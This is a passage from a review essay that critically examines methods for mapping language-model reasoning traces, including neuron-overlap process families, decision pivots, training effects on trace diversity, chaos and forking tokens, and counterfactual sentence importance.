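
Correct traces on one problem usually take several routes through the model's internal activity, but people comparing two of these routes often see the same strategy in both. Most of the evidence comes from SliceGraph, in which Chen and colleagues compare the neurons active while a model wrote each part of a trace. The method doesn't need a list of strategies, so it avoids the main weakness of the labels in the previous section.

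### From active neurons to process families

Chen and colleagues gave three open-weight models, each with 4 or 8 billion parameters, the same 318 problems from four mathematics competitions and the GPQA-Diamond science benchmark. They built a separate graph for each of the 954 pairs of problem and model, using 64 rollouts per graph. The model outputs averaged 10,208 tokens, or about 40 slices of 256 tokens.

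A neuron is a single unit in one layer of the model. For every token, the researchers record the 2,000 most active neurons. They add up the activity over each run of 32 tokens and keep the 500 neurons with the highest totals. Eight of these runs make one slice. After that, they ignore how active each neuron was, so a slice is a set of neurons.

They measure the similarity of two slices by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

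$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose slice A contains neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4, slice B contains 2, 3, 4 and 5, and slice C contains 4, 5, 6 and 7. A and B share three of the five neurons they contain between them, so their overlap is 0.6. B and C share two of six (0.33), and A and C share one of seven (0.14).

Two slices get a link if each is among the other's six most similar slices. An unusual slice may end up with no links, because its six nearest neighbours probably have closer neighbours of their own. A link shows only that two slices had similar activity, not which came first or whether one used the other.

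The next stage serves as the merging step. The researchers divide the graph into blocks, which are groups of at least three slices that stay connected if any one is removed. Two triangles that share a corner form two blocks, because removing the shared corner separates them. A chain of slices forms no block, because removing one from the middle breaks it. This requirement partly protects against the semantic drift that spoiled the first version of semantic step clustering, but a chain that closes into a ring still counts as a block, even if slices on opposite sides have little in common. The graphs have about 50 blocks on average.

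Finally, the researchers reduce each rollout to the set of blocks it visits, ignoring order and repeat visits. They compare these sets with a second Jaccard score that gives rare blocks more weight:

$$J(r, r') = \frac{\sum_{b \in S_r \cap S_{r'}} \omega_b}{\sum_{b \in S_r \cup S_{r'}} \omega_b}, \qquad \omega_b = \frac{1}{c_b}$$

where $S_r$ is the set of blocks that rollout $r$ visits and $c_b$ is the share of rollouts that visit block $b$. They link correct rollouts that score at least 0.05, and Louvain community detection, a forerunner of the Leiden algorithm, sorts the linked rollouts into groups. These groups are the process families. Chen and colleagues call two correct rollouts from different families "process isomers", after molecules made of the same atoms in different arrangements.

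Because of the weights, families depend mostly on the unusual parts of a trace and very little on the parts that all traces share. Suppose two rollouts both visit a block that every rollout visits, which has a weight of 1. Each also visits one block that the other doesn't, which only a tenth of rollouts visit and which has a weight of 10. Their score is 1/(1 + 10 + 10), or 0.048, so they get no link. With equal weights, they would score 0.33.

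### How many families?

Correct rollouts split into more than one family in 85.5% of the 954 problem-model combinations, with an average of 4.66 families. Within a problem, an average of 76.6% of pairs of correct rollouts fell in different families. This second figure adds less than it seems to, because an even split into four or five families would already put 75–80% of pairs in different families.

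The 85.5% is a share of all 954 cases, but only 834 had enough correct rollouts to compare. Of those, 816 (97.8%) had several families. Most of the cases without several families are therefore ones where the model rarely found the answer.

That could mean that almost every problem has several routes, or that the procedure splits almost any set of rollouts into more than one family. Problems with only one sensible solution method would be a useful control, because a good measure should usually find one family for each.

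Correct rollouts from other models also split into several families, on 89.6% of problems for Qwen3-32B, 78.3% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and 67.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-72B. On one competition, HMMT 2025, the figure for Qwen2.5-Math-72B was only 13.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to a strong model solving many problems in nearly the same way every time, but their averages suggest a different explanation for HMMT. The model had 0.47 families per problem there, or about 14 in total, and four of the 30 problems had two or more. At least 20 problems must then have had no family of correct rollouts, presumably because the model hardly ever solved them.

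### Do the families survive another sample?

The researchers first split each graph's rollouts into two halves and looked for families in each half separately. Both halves had several families in 97.2% of the 779 cases where this was possible. However, the halves shared the blocks of the full graph, so this tests only the last stage of the method.

In a stricter, held-out test, they built a graph from 32 rollouts, assigned each slice of the other 32 to the block of its nearest neighbour, and grouped these new rollouts into families. Several families appeared in 91.0% of cases, but the share of pairs of correct rollouts in different families fell from 77.8% to 60.1%.

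The new grouping mostly produced different families. The researchers compared it with the original using normalized mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings, and the median was 0.24. This score isn't corrected for chance, and two unrelated divisions of 32 rollouts into five families would score roughly 0.2. Chen and colleagues accept that the exact families are not stable under this test, and use the test only to support the claim that there are several families. The results don't justify treating "family 3" in one of these graphs as a lasting feature of the model.

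The number of families isn't fixed either. Cases limited to four correct rollouts had an average of 2.3 families, compared with 3.3 for eight rollouts and 4.4 for sixteen. The number keeps growing after new blocks have almost stopped appearing (see the first section), because the same blocks can be combined into new families.

The count also depends on Louvain's resolution setting, which controls how readily the algorithm splits groups:

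| Resolution | Share of correct pairs in different families |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36.5% |
| 1.0 (used for the main results) | 76.6% |
| 1.5 | 86.5% |
| 2.0 | 91.5% |

A resolution of 1 is the usual default, but nothing about reasoning makes it the right choice. So the evidence for more than one family is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of families or for the 76.6% figure.

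In one of several null comparisons, Chen and colleagues rewired the links at random while keeping the number of links at each node. The real graphs divided into families far more cleanly than the rewired ones (the median difference was 35.5 standard deviations). But a network built from similarities will nearly always pass this test, because two things that resemble a third tend to resemble each other. Points scattered evenly over a sheet of paper, each linked to its nearest neighbours, would pass, although they form no natural groups.

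The researchers also tested whether families move between blocks differently. They described each stage of a rollout by the type of block, its position in the trace and whether it was in a region associated with correct answers. For each family, they estimated a table of transition probabilities, much like the Markov chains in the previous section. They then shuffled the family labels among the rollouts and repeated the calculation. In 80.9% of 403 cases, the difference between the real families was larger than in 95% of the shuffles. The figure was 77.4% when they counted only the states that both families visited.

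If the labels carried no information, only about 5% of cases should pass. But the researchers had already grouped the rollouts by the blocks they visited, and the states come from the same blocks. Clustering any data, even noise, produces groups that differ more on that data than random groups do. A more convincing test would scramble the block visits first and then rerun the whole search for families.

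The researchers marked the blocks that correct rollouts favoured and found that these formed two or more disconnected regions in 67.6% of 479 cases. When they shuffled which rollouts were labelled correct, the figure rose to 85.4%. Random labels also produce disconnected regions, so the researchers rightly don't treat their number as evidence of separate routes to success.

### What human readers thought of the families

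In the best check on SliceGraph, two outside annotators who didn't know how the method had grouped the slices read 72 pairs and judged whether the two slices in each pair performed the same reasoning operation. In half of the pairs, both slices came from the same block. Their judgments matched the blocks 88.9% and 90.3% of the time, and the two annotators almost never disagreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.97). Blocks therefore seem to correspond to something a reader can recognize, even though the method never uses the words in the slices.

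Families did less well. The annotators read 77 pairs of correct rollouts from eight cases and judged whether both used the same high-level strategy. They could answer yes, no or uncertain. One annotator's verdicts were as follows:

| | Same strategy | Different strategy | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family (46 pairs) | 34 | 2 | 10 |
| Different families (31 pairs) | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Excluding uncertain verdicts, 94.4% of pairs within a family shared a strategy, but only 47.6% of pairs from different families used different strategies. A second annotator agreed with the first on 90% of the cross-family pairs, so the low figure doesn't come from one annotator's judgment alone.

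Two rollouts from the same family were much more likely to share a strategy than two from different families, so the families are related to strategy. But they clearly divide rollouts more finely than a person naming strategies would. In one pair from different families, the first rollout began with numerical experiments and the second with theory, and the annotator was confident that these were different routes. In about half of the other clear cases, the annotator saw no such difference.

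These verdicts imply that roughly 38% of pairs of correct rollouts differ in strategy, if 76.6% of pairs come from different families, 47.6% of those pairs differ, and 5.6% of the remaining pairs differ. A model that used one strategy in three quarters of its correct rollouts and another in the rest would give a similar rate, 37.5%. SliceGraph's many families are therefore compatible with the roughly two strategies per problem described in the previous section.

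The estimate may well be too high because Chen and colleagues chose cases with at least four families, at least five forks and an accuracy of 40–80%, where real differences were more likely. The annotators saw at most 15,000 characters of each trace, taken from its beginning, middle and end, so they may have missed some changes of method.

### Why did text work for one method and fail for the other?

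Chen and colleagues tried replacing the sets of neurons with embeddings of the text in each slice. Only 21 of the 954 cases produced a usable graph. This seems to conflict with semantic step clustering, which Tyagi, Ivanova and colleagues, in *Global CoT Analysis*, built entirely on the similarity of pieces of text. The two methods differ in nearly every other respect, though:

| | SliceGraph | Semantic step clustering |
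|---|---|---|
| Unit | 256 tokens | About ten tokens |
| Average trace | 10,208 tokens | 316 tokens |
| Basis of similarity | Active neurons | Meaning of the text |
| Rule for grouping | Mutual nearest neighbours, then blocks | Every pair at 0.75 or above, then a language model's votes |
| Aim | Compare the routes of correct rollouts | Predict how a half-finished trace will end |

The size of the unit probably explains much of the conflict. A 256-token slice holds about 25 of the chunks that Tyagi and colleagues used, and would take up most of one of their traces. It might include a calculation, a doubt about it and the start of a new approach. An embedding has to represent all of that as one list of numbers, which may mainly capture the topic. Every slice of every rollout is about the same problem, so their embeddings are all similar. Chen and colleagues give much the same explanation. A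 chunk such as "five digits at four bits each makes 20", by contrast, closely matches other sentences that make the same point and few others.

The grouping rules make the difference larger. When all the similarities are nearly equal, small, incidental variations in wording determine which six slices are nearest to a given slice, and two slices are seldom among each other's nearest six. Semantic step clustering doesn't need to rank neighbours this way. It can leave a chunk ungrouped if nothing scores above the threshold, and its output doesn't have to contain blocks.

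So the 21 cases show only that embeddings of long slices don't work within SliceGraph, at least with the small embedding model tested. The text may still contain recurring steps. Neither group ran its method on the other's units.

It's also hard to know which representation is most accurate. When the researchers compressed the sets of neurons to 50 dimensions, the average number of families fell from 4.66 to about 3.2. They treat this as a loss of real structure and prefer the uncompressed sets partly because these give the most families. But without an independent count of the routes, the higher number could equally be due to the method splitting the traces into too many families.

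### The steps that correct traces share

Chen and colleagues emphasize how correct traces differ, while Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) emphasize what they have in common in *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots*. A decision pivot is a small, checkable fact or logical step that any correct trace has to include. They hypothesize that correct traces all visit the same pivots, whatever else they contain, and that wrong traces miss or contradict at least one.

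To test this, Cho and colleagues had people mark the pivots for 500 questions. They then generated many traces for each question and counted the question as a success if at least one trace mentioned the marked pivots. Depending on the model, the success rate was 85% to 96% with ten traces per question and 93% to 97% with 500 traces.

These figures are high, but they don't test the hypothesis, which is about every correct trace. The measurement only requires one trace, correct or not, to mention a pivot. If each trace had a 20% chance of mentioning a pivot, at least one of ten traces would still mention it 89% of the time. A test of the hypothesis would compare the share of correct traces that visit all the pivots with the share of wrong traces that do.

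There is some indirect evidence that correct traces share pivots. Cho and colleagues used a language model to rewrite several correct traces into one short trace that keeps the pivots most of them shared. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to prefer the short version. Its accuracy on a logical reasoning test rose from 42.0% to 50.4%, a larger gain than with the competing methods they tried. This suggests that traces share useful content, though training on shorter, cleaner text could also help for other reasons. And because the method keeps pivots that most traces share, the result doesn't show that all correct traces must visit them.

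The strict version can't hold for every problem, and Cho and colleagues say they don't claim it does. For example, the two methods for the base-16 problem don't have to share any intermediate step. The hypothesis fits the minimum-square problem from the previous section much better, because every method there has to reach $x = y$.

SliceGraph's score would give the lowest possible weight to a pivot that every correct rollout visits, so two correct rollouts could share all of their pivots and still be placed in different families because of rarer steps around those pivots.

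### How training changes the routes

The routes also depend on how developers trained the model. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, compared supervised fine-tuning on traces written by a stronger model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They generated 256 rollouts per problem and grouped whole traces whose sequences of characters overlapped heavily. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, the average number of groups per problem was:

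| Training after pretraining | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, wrong | AMC 2023, correct | AMC 2023, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 88.2 | 15.1 | 52.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 46.1 | 8.0 | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 22.2 | 82.2 | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 22.6 | 16.8 | 7.6 |

Reinforcement learning removed many of the wrong trajectories, and fine-tuning added correct ones. Reinforcement learning usually also reduced the variety of correct trajectories, although not on AIME 2024 when it followed fine-tuning. The overall pattern was the same on programming problems.

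Some of these changes follow from accuracy, since a model that solves more problems has more correct traces to group and fewer wrong ones. The drop in correct groups after reinforcement learning is more informative, because that training produces more correct traces, yet they fall into fewer groups. However, the traces are grouped by shared characters, so the groups may reflect phrasing more than method, a problem the previous section described for embeddings.

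Matsutani and colleagues also built merged graphs, this time from sentences. They embedded the sentences from all four kinds of model and sorted them into 2,000 clusters, so that the same nodes were available to every model. For each model and problem, they then ranked the nodes by how often rollouts visited them. The number of visits fell roughly exponentially with rank:

$$\log_{10} X(R) = \alpha - \beta R$$

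where $X(R)$ is the share of visits that went to the node of rank $R$, and $\beta$ is the rate of decay. Reinforcement learning made the decay about 2.5 times steeper, while fine-tuning reduced it to about a third. If visits originally fell to a tenth over 50 ranks, the same drop would take 20 ranks after reinforcement learning and 150 after fine-tuning. The pattern was similar for the number of links at each node and for how often a node lay on the shortest path between two others.

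After reinforcement learning, most steps in the traces fall on a few hub nodes, so a merged graph needs far fewer nodes to cover a given share of the traces than it does after fine-tuning. Part of that difference may come from length, because longer traces have room for more kinds of sentence. The fine-tuned models wrote much longer traces, and the researchers had to stop most of the models without fine-tuning at 4,096 tokens instead of 16,000. The two kinds of training also used different data, which Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge they did not control for.

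Both kinds of training increased the proportion of small cycles in these graphs. The researchers interpret the cycles as backtracking and checking, but some may come only from merging, like the cycle in the first section's example. *Topology of Reasoning*, a NeurIPS 2025 poster by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, avoids this problem by drawing a separate graph for the model's answer to each question. They average the model's internal activations over each reasoning step, cluster the averages to make nodes, and connect the nodes in the order that the trace visits them. A cycle then means that the trace itself returned to an earlier node.

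In their example, the task is to find how many hours someone needs to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes. The base model calculates 360 minutes and answers six hours. The reasoning model makes the same mistake, then writes that it should verify the calculation, goes back to the reading speed, and gets 300 minutes, or five hours. Going back to that earlier step creates a loop in its graph, whereas the base model's graph is a straight line.

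Minegishi and colleagues found more cycles in reasoning models than in base models, in larger models than in smaller ones, and on harder tasks. Reasoning models' graphs also had larger diameters, meaning the two most distant connected nodes were further apart. Longer traces could again explain part of this, since a trace with more steps has more chances to return to old nodes and reach new ones. A return to a node also shows only that the model's activity resembled its earlier activity, which could happen when it does the same kind of arithmetic on a different part of the problem.

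Training may change how models use existing routes more than it creates new ones. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* reports that the steps of mathematical reasoning already occupy distinct regions of internal activity in base models, and that reasoning training mainly made traces move faster toward the regions associated with finishing. This is closer to the effect of reinforcement learning on how heavily routes are used than to the new connections that Matsutani and colleagues saw after fine-tuning.

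Even with more routes available, a model may pick a bad one. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes "forks in the road", points in a trace where several continuations could work and the preceding text doesn't determine which to take. For example, a model might reason in words or write a Python program. Fine-tuning data usually contain only one or a few successful traces per problem, with no explanation for the choice of branch. A model that imitates them may learn to choose based on irrelevant cues in the text.

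## Are reasoning traces too unstable to summarise?

Individual traces are unstable, and sometimes a single token decides the answer. It may still be possible to summarise many traces together, because an unpredictable process can go through the same steps at the same rates from one set of samples to the next. Researchers have hardly tested whether reasoning traces do this.

### Three meanings of "chaotic"

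People who call reasoning traces chaotic can mean different things. *Global CoT Analysis* uses the word for its drawings, dense graphs of 100 or 150 rollouts with no obvious structure. Others mean that running the model again gives a different text. The word has a stricter meaning in physics. A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but it magnifies tiny differences, so two runs that start almost identically end up in very different states.

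Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A drawing of 100 rollouts with about 33 nodes each puts about 3,300 visits on one page, so it would probably look tangled even if the traces had a lot in common. Traces that vary widely can also produce a tidy drawing, as they did for the strategies on the minimum-square problem.

Traces can vary without being sensitive to small changes. Rolls of a die vary, but making a six very slightly more likely would barely affect the results of 1,000 rolls. And a sensitive system doesn't vary if it always starts from exactly the same state. With Thinking Machines' arithmetic routines, 1,000 greedy runs on one prompt produced the same text, but a slightly different prompt might still have produced different text.

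An example from *Stochastic CHAOS* shows why the difference matters for a map. Suppose a model has written "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", and gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. If a rounding error swaps the two numbers, greedy decoding switches from "eggs" to "butter", and the rest of the text may change completely. A model that samples its tokens would write "eggs" about half the time before and after the swap. A merged graph summarises the distribution of sampled texts, which such an error can leave almost unchanged.

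### What a tiny nudge does

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for chaos in the physicist's sense. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that turns each token of the prompt into an embedding of 1,536 numbers. Without changing the prompt's words, they added random perturbations of a fixed size, between 0.00025 and 0.0005, to the embeddings. The model then generated text greedily, so differences between runs could not come from sampling.

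At each token, they recorded the model's hidden state, the list of internal numbers from which it computes the next-token probabilities. They measured how far apart two runs were by cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity), using a sliding window of 16 tokens to reduce noise. In a chaotic system, the distance $d$ should at first grow roughly as

$$d(t) \approx d_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

where $d_0$ is the starting distance, $t$ counts tokens and $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. A positive exponent means that small differences grow. At $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, the distance would double about every seven tokens.

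In roughly 90% of pairs, the two runs began with identical tokens and their hidden states stayed close or moved closer together, which gives a negative exponent. Once the tokens differed, the distance between the hidden states jumped and soon levelled off. It had to level off because the model rescales its hidden states and cosine distance can't exceed 2. The exponential curve generally fitted poorly, so Jaca and colleagues also counted the tokens before the two runs first differed.

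This is good evidence of sensitivity, but weaker evidence of chaos in the strict sense. The jumps occur because the model must pick one token at a time. A small internal difference doesn't affect the text until it changes a close choice between tokens, and after that the model is continuing a different text. Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a reliable estimate of the exponent.

The sensitivity also depended on how many earlier tokens the model could attend to. When each token could draw only on itself, the runs never diverged. With very short windows they diverged almost at once. With medium windows they didn't diverge, because identical new tokens had pushed the perturbed prompt out of the window. With longer windows that still included the prompt, they diverged again, but later. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, likewise find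 that the size of a change matters. Perturbations below an input-dependent threshold vanish. In a chaotic regime, rounding errors drive the outputs apart, while larger changes to the input outweigh these errors.

Jaca and colleagues also drew recurrence plots, which show when a run returns to a similar state. Each plot is a grid with a mark in row $i$ and column $j$ if the hidden states at tokens $i$ and $j$ are close. A repeating cycle produces long diagonal lines, and random noise produces scattered dots. Chaotic systems produce short diagonals, because two stretches of the run stay similar for a while and then diverge. The plot for the model's last layer had many short diagonals of different lengths, while the plot for its first layer looked more like noise.

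The plots also had solid blocks, where the run stayed in one region before moving abruptly to another, often as the text changed topic. This is mildly encouraging for dividing traces into steps. But each plot compares a run with itself, so it doesn't show whether different rollouts visit the same regions.

The experiment is weaker evidence about reasoning text than about hidden states. When Jaca and colleagues repeated the comparison with sentence embeddings, the runs separated more gradually. They still compared the texts at matching positions, so two texts that made the same points in a different order could count as far apart, even though they would share every node in a merged graph. Their published example prompts are for essays, one on interstellar propulsion and one on childhood and personality. Such prompts have no correct answer, so the results don't show how often a nudge changes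 a conclusion.

Results from greedy decoding may not carry over to sampled rollouts. Under greedy decoding, the last layer's states were concentrated in a small part of the available space, in a pattern that Jaca and colleagues associate with chaos. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 disrupted this pattern. The comparisons between runs also come from just one small model.

### Where sampled traces divide

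Sampled traces can only part where the model gives more than one token a real chance. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured how often this happens. They collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on competition mathematics problems, and calculated the entropy at each position:

$$H_t = -\sum_{j} p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

where $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $t$. Entropy was below 0.01 for 50.6% of the tokens, which means that one option had roughly 99.9% of the probability. It was above 0.672 for 20% of them, about the value for a 60/40 choice between two tokens.

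The most uncertain tokens were often words that link or redirect an argument, such as "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose". The most certain ones were mainly word endings and parts of formulas or code. A trace of 316 tokens, the average in *Global CoT Analysis*, would have about 63 uncertain tokens at this rate. With two options at each, the model could write more than nine quintillion different texts. It's therefore unsurprising that 1,000 rollouts differ, and we can learn almost nothing about the number of different steps by counting different texts.

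To test whether the uncertain tokens matter, Wang and colleagues changed the sampling temperature for those tokens alone, and then for all the others. Lowering the temperature hurt performance more at the uncertain tokens. This is partly inevitable, since lowering it barely affects a token that already has 99.9% of the probability. After reinforcement learning, more than 86% of the most uncertain positions were still the same as in the base model, Qwen3-14B.

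However, high entropy doesn't always mark a choice of route. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a Llama model tracks football players as they swap positions. At the start of its last sentence, the model gave "At" a probability of 25%, "After" 22% and "Now" 17%, and all three led to the same answer. Earlier, it had chosen "left" (77%) over "right" (22%) for one player's position, and this choice determined the answer. The entropy there was only about 0.56, so the cutoff of 0.672 would have excluded this choice but included the first word of the last sentence.

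Wen and colleagues instead slightly perturb the embeddings of all the tokens before a given token and check whether its probability changes. Most tokens were stable. In their example, the probability of "At" barely changed, while that of "left" fell to 70%. Their better method placed the first mistake in the most suspicious tenth of a response 34% to 45% of the time, depending on the model and the type of problem. Ranking steps by their highest-entropy token did so 13% to 25% of the time.

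The most direct way to find a decisive token is to try the alternatives. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* did this for each token in a greedy answer from GPT-3.5. At each position, the researchers tried up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 completions from each. They then looked for change points, where the distribution of final answers shifts abruptly. This took about a million tokens per question, so they used only about 30 questions for most of their seven tasks.

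At least one change point appeared in 63% of questions about joining the last letters of four names, 43% of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and 27% to 32% of questions in two mathematics sets and a set of linked factual questions. Change points appeared in 7% of short stories and in none of the coin-flip puzzles. Some made obvious sense, as when a question depended on identifying an actress and the answer was settled as soon as the model named the wrong one. Others made less obvious sense. On one arithmetic problem, the most likely answer was $3,528 if an opening parenthesis followed the words "weekly consumption" and $504 if "by" did, and both answers were wrong.

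The researchers also estimated the chance of generating a whole response without sampling a token that greatly changed the likely answers. It averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. Small risks add up over many tokens, so a 1% risk at each of 150 tokens leaves only a 22% chance of avoiding such a token.

These low figures may exaggerate the problem. The researchers weighted each completion by its probability, even though the model had already produced likely completions more often, so a few of the 30 completions could dominate the result and make it noisy. This might explain why the average was only 20% even for the coin-flip puzzles, which had no change points. GPT-3.5 also wrote short answers and rarely had room to recover from a mistake, whereas reasoning models often go back and check.

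### The chance of success along a trace

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* includes reasoning models and tracks the chance of success along whole traces. It defines the potential of a prefix as the probability that the model will answer correctly if it continues from there:

$$\text{pot}(c_{<t}; x) = P(y = y^* \mid c_{<t}, x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $c_{<t}$ is the trace before token $t$, $y$ is the answer the model goes on to give, and $y^*$ is the correct answer. It's the same quantity that the forecasts based on merged graphs tried to predict.

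The researchers divided each trace into 20 pieces and used 128 continuations to estimate the potential after each piece. The figures below are for correct traces on AIME 2024 problems that the model did not always solve. Only the two Qwen3 models are reasoning models.

| Model | Rises at least 40 points in one piece | Falls at least 30 points overall | Never falls more than 10 points in one piece |
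|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 5% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 9.5% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 33% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 40% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55% | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 18% | 36% |

Sampling error makes the last column look worse than it should. If a trace's potential stayed at exactly 50%, estimates from 128 continuations would still show a fall of more than 10 points about two times in three. The rises and falls in the other columns are much too large for sampling error to explain.

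Some of the movements are easy to understand. In one trace, the potential fell when Qwen2.5-7B tried the AM–GM inequality, which was valid but not precise enough for that problem, and rose when the model found that two of the variables had to be equal. In another trace, the potential rose sharply at the word "corresponding", which someone mapping the trace by hand would be unlikely to mark as a turning point. The researchers suspect that the word led the model to state its result rather than continue with unnecessary calculations.

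A model can also settle on a wrong answer early. The researchers measured how often continuations reached the original trace's answer, right or wrong, and found that wrong traces were sometimes as stable as correct ones.

The paper proves that the average potential of correct traces never falls from one token to the next, although the potential of an individual correct trace can. Suppose half of all rollouts take a step after which 80% succeed, and the other half take a step after which 20% succeed. The potential is 50% before the step. Of the rollouts that succeed, 80% took the better step, so their average potential after it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The other 20% took the worse step, and their potential fell from 50% to 20%.

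### Can an unstable process have a stable map?

The findings on forks suggest a serious argument against merged graphs. If a parenthesis can change the answer, a graph that groups similar phrases will probably put the two versions in the same node and hide the fork. A graph detailed enough to keep them apart would have few recurring nodes, so it would not summarise the traces.

A merged graph requires only that the frequencies of different outcomes stay the same across runs, so it doesn't need to predict single traces. In a Galton board, balls fall through rows of pins into bins. A tiny difference at one pin can send a ball left instead of right, so nobody can predict where it will land, but 1,000 balls form nearly the same pile every time. *Stochastic CHAOS* calls this kind of stability in a model's outputs distributional reproducibility, and distinguishes it from bitwise determinism, where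 every run gives the same text.

A standard result in probability gives some support to this reply. Suppose a nudge moves at most $\delta_t$ of the probability from some tokens to others at position $t$, whatever the model has written so far. For a trace of $n$ tokens, the share of rollouts that visit any given node can then change by at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \delta_t$$

If every token were as close a call as the choice between "eggs" and "butter", and 0.001 of the probability moved each time, the share could change by up to 31.6 percentage points over 316 tokens. The real change would probably be far smaller, because about half the tokens are almost certain. But an average trace in *Thought Anchors* has 4,208 tokens, and over that length the limit exceeds 100 points, so it doesn't rule out any change.

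The reply also works only if rollouts keep returning to the same places. SliceGraph gives mixed evidence for this, since new regions soon became rare but new process families kept appearing.

More importantly, another sample of rollouts has to produce the same graph. Some agreement between samples is guaranteed. If the nodes are fixed in advance and 10% of rollouts visit one of them, the figure in a sample of 1,000 will typically be within about one percentage point of 10%. The same would be true of any collection of texts, so it isn't evidence about reasoning. Even with fixed nodes, rare arrows are less reliable. An arrow that one in a thousand rollouts follows has a 37% chance of being absent from the next 1,000.

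But the clustering program creates the nodes from the sample, so its borderline merges could differ in another sample. *Global CoT Analysis* doesn't report building a second graph from new rollouts on the same prompt. Its forecasts of new continuations suggest that some information carries over, but every prefix came from the rollouts used to build the graph. The closest test is by Chen and colleagues, who usually found several families in held-out rollouts too, though not necessarily the same ones.

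Finally, traces that reach the same node should have similar prospects. If half of them have a potential of 80% and the other half 20%, a label of 50% describes neither group. Researchers could check this by resampling from many prefixes that end at the same node and comparing their potentials. If potentials varied almost as much within nodes as across the whole graph, the node labels would not show most of the instability.

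Researchers could also test whether the sensitivity that Jaca and colleagues measured affects the graph. They would build one graph from ordinary rollouts and another from rollouts with perturbed prompt embeddings, then check whether the two differ more than two graphs built from separate samples of ordinary rollouts.

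## Do the links in a graph show what caused what?

Most links in graphs of reasoning traces don't show causes. The arrows in a merged graph record only the order of the steps, even if a second set of rollouts produces the same graph. To test whether one step influenced another, researchers have to change the earlier step and run the model again. Those who have done this often find that the influential steps are not the ones a reader would pick.

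### Three meanings of an edge

An edge from step A to step B can mean any of the following:

| Meaning | Where researchers use it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| B came directly after A | Semantic and algorithmic step clustering, Markov chains | Look through the rollouts |
| B reads as using, checking or correcting A | ReasoningFlow, CoT2Graph, *Reasoning Consensus* | Have someone else label the trace |
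| Changing A changes B | *Thought Anchors*, *Thought Branches* | Change A and run the model again |

SliceGraph's links have none of these meanings, since they only join stretches of text with similar internal activity.

Two steps can be linked under one of the three meanings but not under another. In the invented rollouts on the base-16 problem, the merged graph had an edge between the count and the decimal conversion, but the dependency graph did not. The count may still have influenced the conversion, because the model might not have done the conversion as a check if it hadn't already written "20".

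Edges drawn by reading a trace also depend on the labeller's instructions. For *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o list the earlier sentences that each sentence depends on. They asked it in the prompt to be conservative, but also to make sure a path led from earlier sentences to the final answer. A labeller that follows this instruction will connect the trace to the answer even if the model would have given the same answer without the trace.

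A link between two steps in the text can be mistaken for evidence that one caused the other. Lee and colleagues found that models often correct a step shortly after writing it. The corrected versions were right more often than the originals (84% vs. 64%) and more often fed into a correct final answer (20% vs. 5%). They conclude that these corrections directly steer the reasoning towards the right answer. That is plausible, but their links come from reading the text, and they didn't remove the corrections to test whether the model would have reached the answer anyway.

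### Replacing a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues did test influence, using ten mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved 25–75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem and did the following for each sentence:

1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, and generate 100 continuations.
2. Go back to just before the sentence, and generate 100 continuations in which the model writes a new sentence there.
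3. From the second set, keep only the continuations whose new sentence has a different meaning (a cosine similarity below about 0.8 to the original).
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance:

$$\text{importance} = \sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a) \ln \frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

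where the sum runs over the possible answers $a$. Suppose the only answers are 19 and 20, and the model gives the correct answer, 19, in 80% of continuations with the sentence and 40% without it. The importance is then

$$0.4 \ln \frac{0.4}{0.8} + 0.6 \ln \frac{0.6}{0.2} \approx 0.38$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The order matters, as putting the "with" distribution first would give 0.33.

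Sentences that make a plan or express uncertainty, including those that backtrack, had the highest average importance. Calculations and recalled facts scored lower, although they made up more than half of all sentences. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, gave calculations the highest scores. This is probably because the forced answer changes once the model has worked out the number, even though an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost inevitable.

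In the real trace on the base-16 problem, the chance of a correct answer fell over sentences 6 to 12, as the model worked toward the answer 20. The chance rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began converting to decimal. Forcing an answer at that point does not show this rise, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

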